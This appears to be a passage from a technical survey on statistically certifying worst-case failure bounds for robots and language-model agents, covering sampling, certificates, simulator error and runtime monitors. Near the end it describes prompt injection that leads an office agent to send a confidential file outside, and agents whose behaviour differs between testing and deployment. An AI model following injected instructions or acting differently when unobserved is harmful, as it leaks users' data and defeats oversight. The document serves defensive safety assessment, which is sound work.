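The samples form a tree. Step 4 needs only the average value of the next states, not their full distribution, which C samples may describe very badly because most possible severities won't appear among them. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an average whatever the number of states, so C doesn't depend on that number, even if it is infinite.

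The drawback is the size of the tree. With K choices and T steps, it has (K·C)^T leaves. For K = 2 and C = 100, that is 8 million leaves at T = 3 and about 10^23 at T = 10.

C = 100 is also far too small for a guarantee, which requires all 80,402 averages in the tree at T = 3 to be accurate at the same time. For 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error margin of 0.28 per step, or 0.85 over three steps, so the bound for the robot would exceed 1. To reduce the total margin to 0.03, as in the finite example, the tester needs C ≈ 153,000 and a tree with about 3 × 10^16 leaves, which would take 900 years to simulate at a million steps per second.

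Kearns and colleagues suggest merging nodes at the same level that represent the same state. This greatly reduces the simulation needed for the robot, because it returns to normal so often. The merged tree needs about 15 billion simulated steps for the same margin, or around four hours. If the robot's position and speed also varied continuously, it would almost never return to exactly the same state, and merging would save nothing.

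Pruning can save more. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) describes *Forward Search Sparse Sampling*, an algorithm that keeps lower and upper bounds for the branches and skips any branch that cannot affect the result.

No algorithm can avoid an exponential number of simulator calls in general. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a binary tree in which only one randomly chosen leaf gives a reward. An algorithm that only has a simulator must make on the order of 2^T calls to find that leaf. The combination lock has the same structure.

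Under further assumptions, the number of samples needed can grow much more slowly. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) draws one set of next states per level and uses it for all the choices at that level. For each choice, it weights each next state by the state's probability density under that choice divided by the density from which the state was drawn. Its error bounds require a number of samples that is polynomial in the horizon, if the value function is regular enough, the sampled actions include some close to the best, and the densities overlap sufficiently. The combination lock violates the overlap condition, because each choice leads to a state that the other choice cannot reach. A tester who relies on this method therefore has to show that the environment contains nothing like the lock.

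### Discretisation and smoothness

A tester can also divide the severities into cells, test one severity in each cell and allow for the differences within a cell. This needs a limit on how fast the worst-case failure probability can change with x. For the robot, such a limit follows from the model. With k steps left, crowding at severity x has the value

x + (1−x) · V_{k−1}(N),

which rises by at most 1 for each unit of x. Crossing has the same value at every severity. Two severities that differ by 0.05 therefore have worst-case failure probabilities that differ by at most 0.05. Mathematicians say that the function is Lipschitz continuous with constant 1.

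With four cells of width 0.1, every severity is within 0.05 of the middle of its cell. The tester starts the simulated robot at each of the four midpoints, estimates the values there, and adds 0.05 to each estimate before using it for the rest of the cell. Disorientation occurs half the time at each step, so these additions raise the result of backward induction by 0.0375 in total. The statistical margin adds 0.03, as before.

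| Cells | Simulated steps | Typical 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400,000 | 0.379 |
| 40 | 4.1 million | 0.345 |
| 400 | 50 million | 0.341 |

All three bounds are sound, and even the slowest to compute takes less than a minute at a million steps per second. Beyond 40 cells, the statistical margin dominates, so finer cells hardly help. The method needs more computation when there are more variables. If the state has six continuous quantities and the tester divides each into 40 cells, there are about 4 billion cells to test.

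Grover and colleagues use smoothness without a fixed grid. If a tested state s′ has upper value Û(s′) and the constant is L, then any other state s has at most the value

Û(s′) + L · distance(s, s′).

The algorithm takes the lowest such limit over all the tested states. It can focus on areas where the upper values are high, and each new result lowers the limits nearby. It treats the adversary's choices in the same way, so a bystander may also choose from a continuous range, such as how close to stand. It also computes a lower value, so the user can stop at any time and read off a correct interval. These intervals are certain, rather than holding at some confidence level, provided the algorithm can compute averages over the next states to any precision. A tester who only has a simulator has to add a statistical margin, as in the table.

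Grover and colleagues address the general problem, which has no deadline and is undecidable, so they also have to assume that every run eventually reaches either the target or a region from which the target is unreachable. A finite horizon makes that assumption unnecessary. Their prototype solved one- and two-dimensional navigation models.

The tester must know the value of the constant L, not just that one exists. Grover and colleagues show this with a failure probability that rises and falls periodically. For any finite set of test points, there is a wave that equals 1 at all of them and drops close to 0 in between. The reverse is dangerous for safety tests, because the failure probability could be 0 at every tested point and close to 1 between them. Suppose a bystander may stand anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 metres from the robot, and the robot's sensor fails only at distances between 0.713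 and 0.714 metres. Tests at every whole centimetre would miss the fault, but a worst-case bystander would stand within that range. Limiting the change in failure probability to 1 per metre would rule out such a narrow spike, but the tester needs a reason to believe the limit holds. Grover and colleagues leave finding the constant to expert knowledge or specialised algorithms.

Learned agents make this harder because a network that always takes its highest-scoring action can switch from braking to swerving when its input changes slightly, and the failure probability may jump at that point. Grover and colleagues' algorithm can handle jumps if the user knows where they are. In their example, a robot moves near a cliff, and the algorithm only transfers results between states on the same side of the edge. The decision boundaries of a large network are much harder to locate than a cliff. If the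 policy instead chooses actions at random, with probabilities that change gradually with the input, those jumps disappear, though the constant may still be large.

Researchers have also trained networks to group states into a simpler model and measured how far that model deviates from the real system. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes current estimates of this deviation as conservative and notes that they often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot trains in the main corridor, and its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe even though forklifts drive there. An adversary makes this problem worse because it benefits from steering the robot into areas where nobody has measured the error.

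### Supermartingale certificates

A certificate can cover infinitely many states at once. It is a function B that assigns every state a non-negative number, like a danger score, and is at least 1 in every failed state. If the expected value of B cannot rise in any step, whatever the adversary chooses, then the worst-case failure probability is at most B(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. A quantity whose expected value cannot rise in this way is called a supermartingale.

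To prove the bound, we stop each run when it fails, so a failed run's score stays at 1 or more. Since the expected score never rises, the average score at the end is at most B(s₀). Failed runs score at least 1 and the others at least 0, so the share of failed runs is at most B(s₀). The argument holds for adversaries that remember the whole run, because the condition applies to every state and every choice.

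If failure is certain in the long run, as it is for the robot, no such function can give a bound below 1. A finite horizon allows a weaker condition, in which the expected score may rise by at most c per step. The average after T steps is then at most B(s₀) + c·T, so

p\* ≤ B(s₀) + c · T.

For the robot with graded disorientation, the following certificate works with c = 2/15:

B(N) = 0, B(x) = x − 2/15 and B(F) = 1.

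There are four conditions to check:

| Situation | Expected score after the step | Highest score allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, bystander crosses | 0.02 | 0.133 |
| Normal, bystander crowds | 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.133) = 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Severity x, bystander crosses | 0.02 | x |
| Severity x, bystander crowds | x | x |

All four hold for every x between 0.2 and 0.6. The failure probability over three steps is therefore at most 3 × 2/15 = 0.4 for every bystander. This bound is looser than the others, but its proof needs no simulation and has no confidence level. The bound weakens as the horizon grows. For five steps it is 0.67, compared with a true worst case of 0.503, and for ten steps it is more than 1.

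A certificate that also depends on the number of steps left can be tighter. Its expected value must not rise from one step to the next, and backward induction produces the best function of this kind, which gives exactly 0.311. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) sets out conditions for such certificates over a bounded horizon. There, the certificate must stay below the probability of success, which means reaching a target region without first entering an unsafe one. Subtracting the certificate's value from 1 gives an upper limit on the probability of failure.

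Other certificates bound the probability of success when there is no deadline. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) calls them reach-avoid supermartingales. In the usual version, the score is at most 1 at the start and at least β in every unsafe state, and its expected value falls by at least a small fixed amount per step until the system reaches the target. The system then succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/β, so with β = 1,000 the failure probability is at most 0.001. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives the same bound for systems in continuous time.

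### Training and checking a neural certificate

For a realistic system, nobody can guess a certificate by hand, so researchers train a neural network to compute the score. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes a loop of training and searching for counterexamples as the state of the art:

1. Sample states and train the network to satisfy the conditions at those states.
2. Divide the state space into cells and check the conditions for every state in each cell.
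3. If a cell fails the check, add states from it to the training data and train again.
4. Stop when all the cells pass.

Step 2 proves that the trained guess is correct. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) does this with interval-bound propagation, which replaces each input with an interval and calculates, layer by layer, an interval certain to contain the network's output.

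Intervals make the result somewhat pessimistic. For example, the last condition in the robot's table requires x ≤ x. Interval arithmetic treats the two sides separately, so for a cell from 0.2 to 0.3, the left side can be as high as 0.3 and the right side as low as 0.2. The check therefore fails, as it does for any cell width above zero, and the certificate needs some slack. With B(x) = x − 0.125 and c = 0.15, the condition becomes x ≤ x + 0.025, and 16 cells of width 0.025 pass, but the bound for three steps rises from 0.4 to 0.45.

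The neural certificate in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* covers systems with trigonometric equations and neural controllers, including an inverted pendulum that must stay upright under random disturbances. *Training with Hard Constraints* also trains the controller and the certificate together, which can make the controller easier to certify. A developer would have to do this joint training before freezing the policy.

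These methods need equations for how the system moves, not just a simulator, because step 2 calculates the expected score over a whole cell. Delgrange objects that methods based on neural certificates either need full, differentiable equations or an accurate model, or don't scale to large domains. Marzari and colleagues argue that learned certificates shift the burden of verification, because somebody has to verify another neural network. Checking the conditions only at random states would avoid the need for equations, but it would show at best that the conditions hold in most states, and an adversary could steer the system into the rest.

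Certificate papers also usually treat the environment as random noise rather than as an adversary, so their certificates bound the failure probability only under that noise. To cover every adversary, the conditions must hold for each choice the adversary is permitted to make. For the robot, this raises the number of conditions from two to four. If a bystander's choice is continuous, it adds a dimension that step 2 has to divide into cells.

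### Adversaries from a simple class

A tester may instead accept a bound that covers only a limited class of adversaries. The earlier test of 32 rules did this for a finite class. Kearns and colleagues refer to a companion result for infinite classes, such as strategies with limited memory or strategies that choose using a linear function of the state. If the class is not too complex, the time needed to find a near-best strategy in it doesn't depend on the number of states. Complexity here is a version of the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how many different patterns of outcomes a class can produce on the same data.

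Suppose the bystander always crowds a normal robot and crowds a disoriented one only if the severity is at least θ. There are infinitely many such rules, one for every θ. The tester draws the random numbers for N runs in advance and tests every rule with the same numbers. In each run of three steps, at most one decision depends on θ, so the verdict changes at most once as θ increases. Across the N runs, the rules therefore produce at most N+1 different patterns of verdicts.

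A standard form of the VC inequality then limits the probability that any rule's observed failure rate is off by more than ε to

4 · (2N+1) · e^(−Nε²/8).

For ε = 0.03 and 99% confidence, the tester needs about 166,300 runs, compared with 2,559 for a single rule. With that many runs, the upper limits hold for every θ at once. The highest observed failure rate will be close to 0.300, for a bystander who always crowds, so the tester can report a bound of about 0.33 for the class.

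That number exceeds the true worst case of 0.311 only because of the margin, since the class contains only memoryless rules. With many more runs and a margin of 0.005, the bound would be about 0.305, which is correct for the class but too low to cover every bystander.

The bound also requires the highest observed failure rate in the class. With one parameter, the tester can try every θ that makes a difference. With many parameters, the tester has to optimise over θ. Kearns and colleagues note that for smoothly parameterised classes the time per gradient step grows only linearly with the horizon. Gradient descent may still end in a local optimum, however, and the reported bound may then be too low even for the class, just as with a weak learned adversary.

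Large neural networks are poor candidates for such a class because the required number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by ε². For a network with a million weights and a margin of ε = 0.03, that means about a billion runs. A simple class makes most sense when the environment is a simple device, such as an automatic door whose controller has two adjustable settings.

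### Agents with memory

A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. The system's state must include this list, and 32 numbers of 32 bits each have 2^1024 possible values. SMC against one adversary works as before, because the simulator runs the network. Sparse sampling also works if the simulator can save and restore the hidden state. A grid over the hidden state would be too large, since even ten cells per number would give 10^32 cells.

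Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for such agents called RNN-ProVe. It considers one situation at a time, such as a robot standing in front of an obstacle, and estimates the share of possible hidden states that would make the agent take an undesired action there. Many lists of numbers could never arise in practice, so the method first has to exclude them:

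1. During training, record which hidden states occur in which situations.
2. Train a classifier to recognise hidden states that are feasible in a given situation.
3. Draw random hidden states and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on each of them and count the undesired actions.

The stated margin is the sum of the classifier's error rate on held-out data, an allowance for estimating that rate and an allowance for the sampling in step 4. Both allowances come from Hoeffding's inequality. Marzari and Marchesini tested the method on agents that navigate grids with obstacles, drawing a million hidden states each time:

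| Grid | Hidden states kept | Undesired share | Stated margin, 99% confidence | Share without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 127,359 | 1.42% | 1.00 points | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 110,293 | 13.37% | 1.05 points | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | 127,015 | 0.79% | 2.61 points | 4.94% |

Each estimate took less than 0.03 seconds. A method that calculates the share by dividing up the space of hidden states, using the same classifier, gave 1.43% and 13.01% on the two smaller grids in about 4 and 18 minutes, and did not finish within 45 minutes on the largest. Without the classifier (last column), most of the hidden states tested could never occur, and many of the undesired actions are false alarms.

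The stated margins look too narrow, however. They include the classifier's error rate only once, but the reported share covers only the hidden states it accepts, about an eighth of those drawn, so a small error rate over all the draws can change that share a lot. On the largest grid, the classifier is wrong in 1.64% of cases. If it erred equally often on the random draws, and always by rejecting feasible hidden states that lead to undesired actions, the true share would be about 12% instead of 0.79%. The comparison with the slower method doesn't rule this out, because that method used the same classifier. On the smallest grid, Marzari and Marchesini could also compare the classifier with an exact feasibility test, and the results were nearly identical.

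Even with a correct margin, the result would not bound failure within T steps. It counts all hidden states equally, however often they arise, and ignores how likely the agent is to reach the situation. An adversary may be able to choose the events that lead up to that situation. If some sequence of moves always produces one of the undesired 1.42% of hidden states, the agent will take the wrong action every time against an adversary that plays it. Such a sequence may also be missing from the training data, in which case the classifier could reject the hidden states it produces. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their guarantees depend on how well training covered the feasible histories.

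RNN-ProVe is typical in this respect. Marzari and colleagues list only three methods in their survey that analyze several steps, while all the others check single decisions. They point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, because small errors add up.

For a guarantee over T steps, the tester has to treat the hidden state as part of the system and let the adversary base its actions on that state throughout the run. A real bystander cannot read the robot's memory, so the resulting bound may be loose, but it still holds. Agents built on language models pose the same problem on a larger scale, because their memory includes all the text they have read.

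## Carrying the bound from tests to deployment

The certified bound of 0.343 for the simulated robot applies to a real hall only if the deployed system matches the tested one in six respects. For the robot, a mismatch in any of them can push the worst case above 0.343:

| What must match | Example of a mismatch | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | After an update, the robot swerves whenever someone crosses | 0.36 |
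| Start state | The robot is already disoriented when it sets off | 0.526 |
| Transition behaviour | Worn wheels raise the risk of crowding a disoriented robot from 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.385 |
| Adversary's powers | The bystander can trip the robot | 1 |
| Monitor | The hall's owner also counts disorientation as a failure | 0.875 |
| Horizon | A delivery takes five steps | 0.503 |

An engineer can check the policy version, the monitor and the horizon by comparing files and specifications. The other three depend on the hall, so the engineer needs evidence from there.

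Start states often vary between runs. Software engineers call the probabilities with which different demands arise an operational profile. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) defines a system's failure probability relative to such a profile, so the same program can have different failure probabilities in two workplaces. If the test cases follow the wrong profile, a tester can reweight their results, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes. If the robot starts half its tests in a normal state and half disoriented, the average worst case is 0.419. If it starts only one delivery in ten disoriented, reweighting gives 0.333. A tester who doesn't trust the one-in-ten estimate should use the least favourable start state, which has a worst case of 0.526.

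### The cost of simulator error

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose that for every state and every choice, the simulator's distribution of next states is within total variation distance α of the real one.

Now imagine the simulator and the real hall running side by side with the same policy and the same adversary. Two distributions at distance α have 1−α of their probability in common. We can therefore link their random draws so that both produce the same next state with probability at least 1−α. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same device, known as a maximal coupling. As long as the two runs agree, the adversary has seen the same history in both and makes the same choice, even if it remembers everything. The runs therefore still agree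 after T steps with probability at least (1−α)^T. The verdicts can differ only if the runs do, so

|Pr_σ(failure within T steps, real) − Pr_σ(failure within T steps, simulated)| ≤ 1 − (1−α)^T.

This holds for every adversary σ, and therefore also for p\*.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, obtain the factor (1−α)^T by tracking how much probability two models still share after each step. They point out that the usual proofs count the full error again at every step, as if runs that had already separated could separate again. For failure probabilities, that reasoning gives a bound of α·T, which exceeds 1 on long runs. An example adapted from theirs shows that the sharper bound cannot be improved. If the simulated agent never fails and the real one fails with probability α at each step, the two failure probabilities differ by exactly 1−(1−α)^T.

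| Error per step α | T = 3 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.634 | practically 1 |

With α = 0.001 and T = 100, the simulator error may add up to 0.095 to the failure probability. If the tester has run enough simulations to reduce the statistical margin to 0.01, the simulator error can still be more than nine times as large, and more simulations won't reduce it. Limiting the simulator error to 0.01 over 100 steps requires an α of about 0.0001.

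The formula can be very pessimistic when the error affects only part of the model. The worn wheels change one row of the robot's table by 0.1. The formula allows the worst case to rise by 0.271 over three steps, but it rises by only 0.074. A tester who knows which parts of the simulator may be wrong can run backward induction with the least favourable probabilities in those parts and leave the rest unchanged.

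Errors in simulated sensors also matter, because the agent acts on what it observes. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) proves a version of the result for policies that remember past observations, in which the errors in observations and transitions add up along the run.

### Estimating the simulator's error

To estimate α, a tester can put the real robot into each state, have someone cross or crowd it, and compare the observed frequencies of the next states with the simulator's probabilities. The observed frequencies are themselves inexact. If there are m possible next states, their distance from the true distribution after n trials is a or more with probability at most

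(2^m − 2) · e^(−2na²).

The robot has three possible next states and four state-choice pairs. For a = 0.01 and 99% confidence over all four pairs, the tester needs ln(6 · 4/0.01)/(2 · 0.01²), or about 38,900, real trials per pair. For a = 0.001, the number rises to 3.9 million.

Suppose the largest observed difference is 0.004. With the allowance of 0.01, the tester can claim that α is at most 0.014, which adds 0.041 to the failure bound over three steps. The bound for the real hall is then 0.343 + 0.041 = 0.384. It holds with 98% confidence, because the simulation and the estimate of α may each be wrong with probability 1%.

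Using the simulator saves no trials for this robot. Certifying the robot directly takes 35,451 trials per pair, fewer than estimating α to within 0.01 takes, and the tester could run them in the hall. A simulator is more useful if there are other grounds for trusting it, such as physical measurements that hold for many states at once.

Total variation also works badly for continuous quantities. If the simulated robot stops after exactly 1 metre and the real one stops after 1.001 metres, the distance between the two distributions is 1, the largest possible value, although the difference may be harmless. A tester would then have to argue that nearby states carry similar risks.

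Comparing whole runs avoids the error per step. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents SureSim, which evaluates a robot under a few conditions both in reality and in simulation. It uses these pairs to correct the bias in a much larger set of simulated runs. For failure events, a simple inequality captures the idea:

Pr(real run fails) ≤ Pr(simulated run fails) + Pr(real run fails but its simulated partner does not).

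If 459 pairs contain no case of the second kind, its probability is at most 0.01 with 99% confidence. This reduces the number of real runs needed when the agent fails fairly often and the simulator predicts which runs will fail. It doesn't help when failures are rare, because 459 real runs without a failure would give the same limit without a simulator. SureSim estimates average performance over a distribution of environments, so its result doesn't cover every adversary.

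### A proof that combines model error and sampling error

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, combine the two kinds of error in one proof. RECREG is a shield, a program that checks each action a learning agent proposes and replaces it with a backup policy's action if the risk is too high. In one version, the shield doesn't know the environment's probabilities and works as follows:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the transitions seen so far.
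2. Use SMC on this estimated model to find the probability of a violation within H steps if the agent takes the proposed action and the backup policy then takes over.
3. Allow the action only if the estimate is at most r − e, where r is the permitted risk and e is an allowance for error.

The proof assigns half of e to errors in the estimated model and half to SMC. Each part may fail with probability δ, so the check is wrong with probability at most 2δ. The proof also assumes that any action that is too risky shows its risk within H steps.

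One step of the published proof is wrong by a factor of two. Goodall and Belardinelli allow a model error of e/H per step and conclude that it changes the violation probability by at most e/2. They get this figure by averaging the difference between the two models over all times up to H. But a violation within H steps depends on the whole run, and their lemma limits the difference at time H to e. Suppose H = 100, e = 0.01, and the real system fails with probability 0.0001 at each step while the model predicts no failures. The model then underestimates the risk by 0.00995, almost twice the claimed limit of 0.005.

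The result holds if the shield calculates the model's risk exactly, because e covers the whole model error. If the shield uses statistical model checking (SMC) instead, the total error can reach 1.5e, so the shield may allow an action whose risk is above r. Halving the permitted model error per step to e/(2H) fixes the proof. This requires four times as much data but doesn't change the theorem's stated growth rate.

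The amount of data is the larger obstacle. For 1,000 states, four actions, H = 100 and e = 0.01, the repaired proof requires about 141 billion observations of each state-action pair for 99% confidence in the model. In the experiments, RECREG almost always reached the required safety level with far less data. The exceptions were mainly in larger environments, where the estimates were less reliable.

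### Many episodes

A deployed agent repeats its task, so even a small risk per episode adds up. Suppose the failure probability is at most 0.001 in each of 1,000 episodes. The union bound adds these limits, which gives an uninformative upper bound of 1 on the probability of at least one failure. If the episodes are independent, that probability is at most 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63.

The limit of 0.63 also holds against an adversary that learns from one episode to the next, as long as every episode starts from a certified start state and the bound of 0.001 covers all adversaries. Whatever the adversary has learned from earlier episodes, the bound already covers the strategy it uses in the next one.

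Without such a reset, a failure can be certain. Suppose a counter in the agent's software crashes the agent once every 1,000 episodes, and nobody knows the counter's initial value. Each episode then has a failure probability of 0.001, but any 1,000 consecutive episodes will include a failure.

To keep the risk of failure over 1,000 episodes below 0.01, the bound per episode must be about 0.00001. Establishing that bound with 99% confidence against a single adversary takes about 460,500 simulated runs without a failure. The simulator error must also shrink, because it adds to the risk in every episode. The confidence level stays the same however many episodes there are, because they all rely on the same test.

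### When the guarantee ends

Retraining produces a new policy that the old runs didn't test. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, define certification as a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. They argue that a learned system's specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. A change in any of them therefore calls for a new assessment.

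The coupling argument sometimes lets a tester keep part of an old bound. If the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones by at most β in every state, the failure probability changes by at most 1−(1−β)^T. This doesn't help with a network that always takes its highest-scoring action, because changing the action in even one state makes β equal to 1. Frequent updates also lower the confidence that every bound is correct. If a developer certifies twelve monthly versions at 99% each, the probability that all twelve bounds are correct may be as low as 88%.

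The environment can also change while the agent stays the same. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) monitors how often different kinds of demand occur and updates the estimated risk when the mix changes. If a kind of demand makes up a share p of the total and the agent has passed all t tests on it, it contributes p/(t+2) to the estimate. Suppose the robot has passed all 998 tests on dry floors and all 98 on wet floors, and a tenth of its deliveries are on wet floors. The estimated risk is 0.9/1,000 + 0.1/100 = 0.0019. In a rainy season with half the deliveries on wet floors, it rises to 0.0055, and 258 more wet-floor tests without a failure would bring it back to 0.0019. These estimates are Bayesian averages rather than 99% upper limits, and they assume that the risk on each kind of floor stays constant.

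Memory that persists between episodes also invalidates the guarantee, because the second episode may start in a state that the test never used. If staff return the robot to normal after each delivery, the worst bystander causes at least one failure in two deliveries with probability 1 − 0.689², or 0.525. If disorientation can carry over, the two deliveries form one run of six steps, and the worst-case failure probability rises to 0.577. A developer can erase the memory between episodes, certify the agent from every memory state it might carry over, or extend the horizon to cover the agent's whole period of service.

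### When behaviour responds to testing

The certified bound assumes that the agent and its environment behave in deployment as they did in the test. For the environment, Ashok and colleagues require that either the tester controls the adversary's choices or the adversary plays fairly. A similar condition applies to the agent, because even a frozen policy may receive different inputs in deployment than in the test. If the agent responds to the difference, the deployed system reaches states that the test didn't cover.

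Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a finite assessment cannot bound behaviour that changes only after certification, so more runs of the same test cannot provide that bound. A developer therefore needs separate evidence that the agent behaves the same way in deployment as in testing, or controls that remain in place during use.

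### What runtime monitoring can add

A monitor can check the conditions of the guarantee during deployment. It can confirm the policy version, block a delivery from starting in an untested state, and stop the robot when the horizon ends. It can also count failures and withdraw the robot from service when there are too many.

Counting failures is a slow way to detect a rise in the failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose the failure probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 per episode, and the monitor raises an alarm when the record is 100 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one. On average, the alarm comes after more than 327 episodes and three failures. Warning signs such as near misses are more frequent and can trigger an earlier alarm if engineers know how they relate to failures.

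Singh analyses a monitor that permanently stops the system when there is strong evidence that harmful events exceed a reference rate. If the true rate stays at or below the reference, the probability of a false alarm is below a chosen limit. Even against an adversary that knows the monitor's rule, the number of events above the reference grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of tasks. In trials of 24 simulated tasks, the monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 on average, but it also reduced the number of tasks carried out from 24 to 12.21, so violations per task fell only from 0.50 to 0.31. The guarantee requires trustworthy records of outcomes, and the monitor doesn't undo harm that occurs before the alarm.

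Records from real use are often incomplete. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence for every possible version of an uncertain record and reporting the lowest. Suppose the robot's log shows two failures in 5,000 deliveries, plus three more deliveries with unknown outcomes. Counting only the known failures gives a 99% upper limit of 0.0017. If all three unknown deliveries failed, the limit is 0.0026, and the operator should report that figure.

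Public rules and guidance already call for some of this monitoring. Singh notes that the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes monitoring after deployment, along with incident response and decommissioning. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to establish a system for monitoring them once they are on the market.

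## Applying the method to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that calls a large language model in a loop. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of this text is a request to use a tool, such as a mail program or a web browser. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model receives at the next call.

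Suppose an office agent answers incoming mail and can open a confidential file. Its developer wants to claim that, whatever the incoming mail contains, the probability that the agent sends this file to an outside address within 50 tool calls is at most b.

### The parts of the model

| Part | For the office agent |
|---|---|
| State | the full context, the mailbox and files, the number of calls left |
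| Step | one model call and the tool call it requests |
| Frozen policy | model version, system instructions, sampling settings, tools and surrounding code |
| Environment's choices | user messages and tool results that outsiders can influence |
| Failure event | the confidential file goes to an outside address by call 50 |

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) includes the task state, the memory and the history of tool calls in an agent's state, with labels such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded". The state should also include the outside world. Sharing a folder is harmless if it is empty but a failure if a colleague has just moved the confidential file there, and the agent's context may be the same in both cases.

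The typical attack is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a message or a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The developer has to decide which texts the adversary may write. For the office agent, the developer might let the adversary write the body of every incoming message but not the system instructions.

A failure should be a change that ordinary code can check. AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools, has fixed functions that check whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) relies on these functions. If the failure depends on meaning, such as whether a reply misleads a customer, testers often use another language model as a judge. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), a judge that combines rules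 with a language model matched human judgments on 93% of 200 audited outcomes.

A tester can correct for failures that the monitor misses. If the monitor catches at least a share c of all failures, and its verdicts give an upper limit u on the failure probability, then the true failure probability is at most u/c. With c = 0.8, this raises the limit by 25%. But a real attacker may seek out failures that the monitor misses, so a value of c measured on ordinary failures can be too high.

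### What carries over and what does not

SMC against a single attacker needs only repeated runs, a horizon and a verdict on each run, so it works for language-model agents as it does for the robot. The main obstacle is time. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies SMC to a simulation of many simple agents, one of which uses a language model. Twenty runs with 61 model calls each took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the original simulation. At that speed, running 3,000 episodes of 50 calls one after another would take almost 13 days.

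Restarting the agent is easy in a sandbox, where the tester can restore the context, mailbox and files from a saved copy. This even provides generative access. Live websites and real accounts can't be restored this way.

The bounds over all adversaries are much harder to transfer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible messages of 100 tokens. Contexts rarely repeat, so a method that keeps an upper bound for each pair of state and choice would leave almost all of these bounds at 1. Sparse sampling can handle infinitely many states, but it still has to try every choice, which here means every message.

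One could instead bound the failure probability of each turn of a conversation separately. If every turn is safe with probability at least q from any safe state of the conversation, then k turns are all safe with probability at least q^k. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) points out that this bound decays exponentially. With q = 0.99 and 50 turns, it guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 0.395. The paper tightens the bound by grouping similar parts of a conversation and tracking how the safety margin changes, but the tester still needs a valid bound for each turn.

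Many developers use a model hosted by another company, which may change it without notice. Such changes can also make the test runs dependent. Suppose the host picks one of two versions at random each morning, and one always leaks the file while the other never does. A tester who runs all 3,000 episodes on one day has a 50% chance of seeing no leak and reporting a failure probability of at most 0.1%, although the agent leaks on half of all days.

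### Learning a model from observed runs

Since nobody can list every context, some researchers group contexts into a few abstract states and learn the transition probabilities between those states. Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods for learned policies work on some abstraction of the agent and its environment.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) builds and checks a model of an agent's behavior while the agent is running. The developer defines the model's states and actions by hand. For RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs, the states include "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", and the actions are its tools. AgentGuard updates the observed transition frequencies after each tool call, and the model checker Storm periodically recalculates properties such as the highest probability of a successful fix. If a value crosses a threshold, AgentGuard can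 alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

Its MDP assigns the open choices to the agent, whereas the guarantee p\* ≤ b assigns them to the environment. The highest probability of success is therefore what the agent could achieve with the best choice of tools, which may be far higher than what it does achieve. The highest probability of failure would cover every choice of tools, but only if tool results occur as often as they did in the observed runs, which excludes an attacker who changes them.

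AgentGuard also has no error bounds. In Koohestani's illustration, RepairAgent searches the code base after 75% of its hypotheses. If that figure came from three cases out of four, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval would be 0.19 to 0.99. Koohestani presents the system as a proof of concept and acknowledges that runtime verification cannot prove anything about unobserved paths.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, add a statistical guarantee. Their system works as follows:

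1. Experts choose predicates, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". The abstract state is the list of answers.
2. The system records runs and counts the transitions between abstract states.
3. It adds one to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible, so that none gets probability zero merely because it hasn't occurred yet.
4. The resulting frequencies define a Markov chain.
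5. During use, PRISM calculates the probability of staying safe from the current abstract state.
6. If this probability falls below a threshold, the system adds a warning to the agent's prompt or stops the agent.

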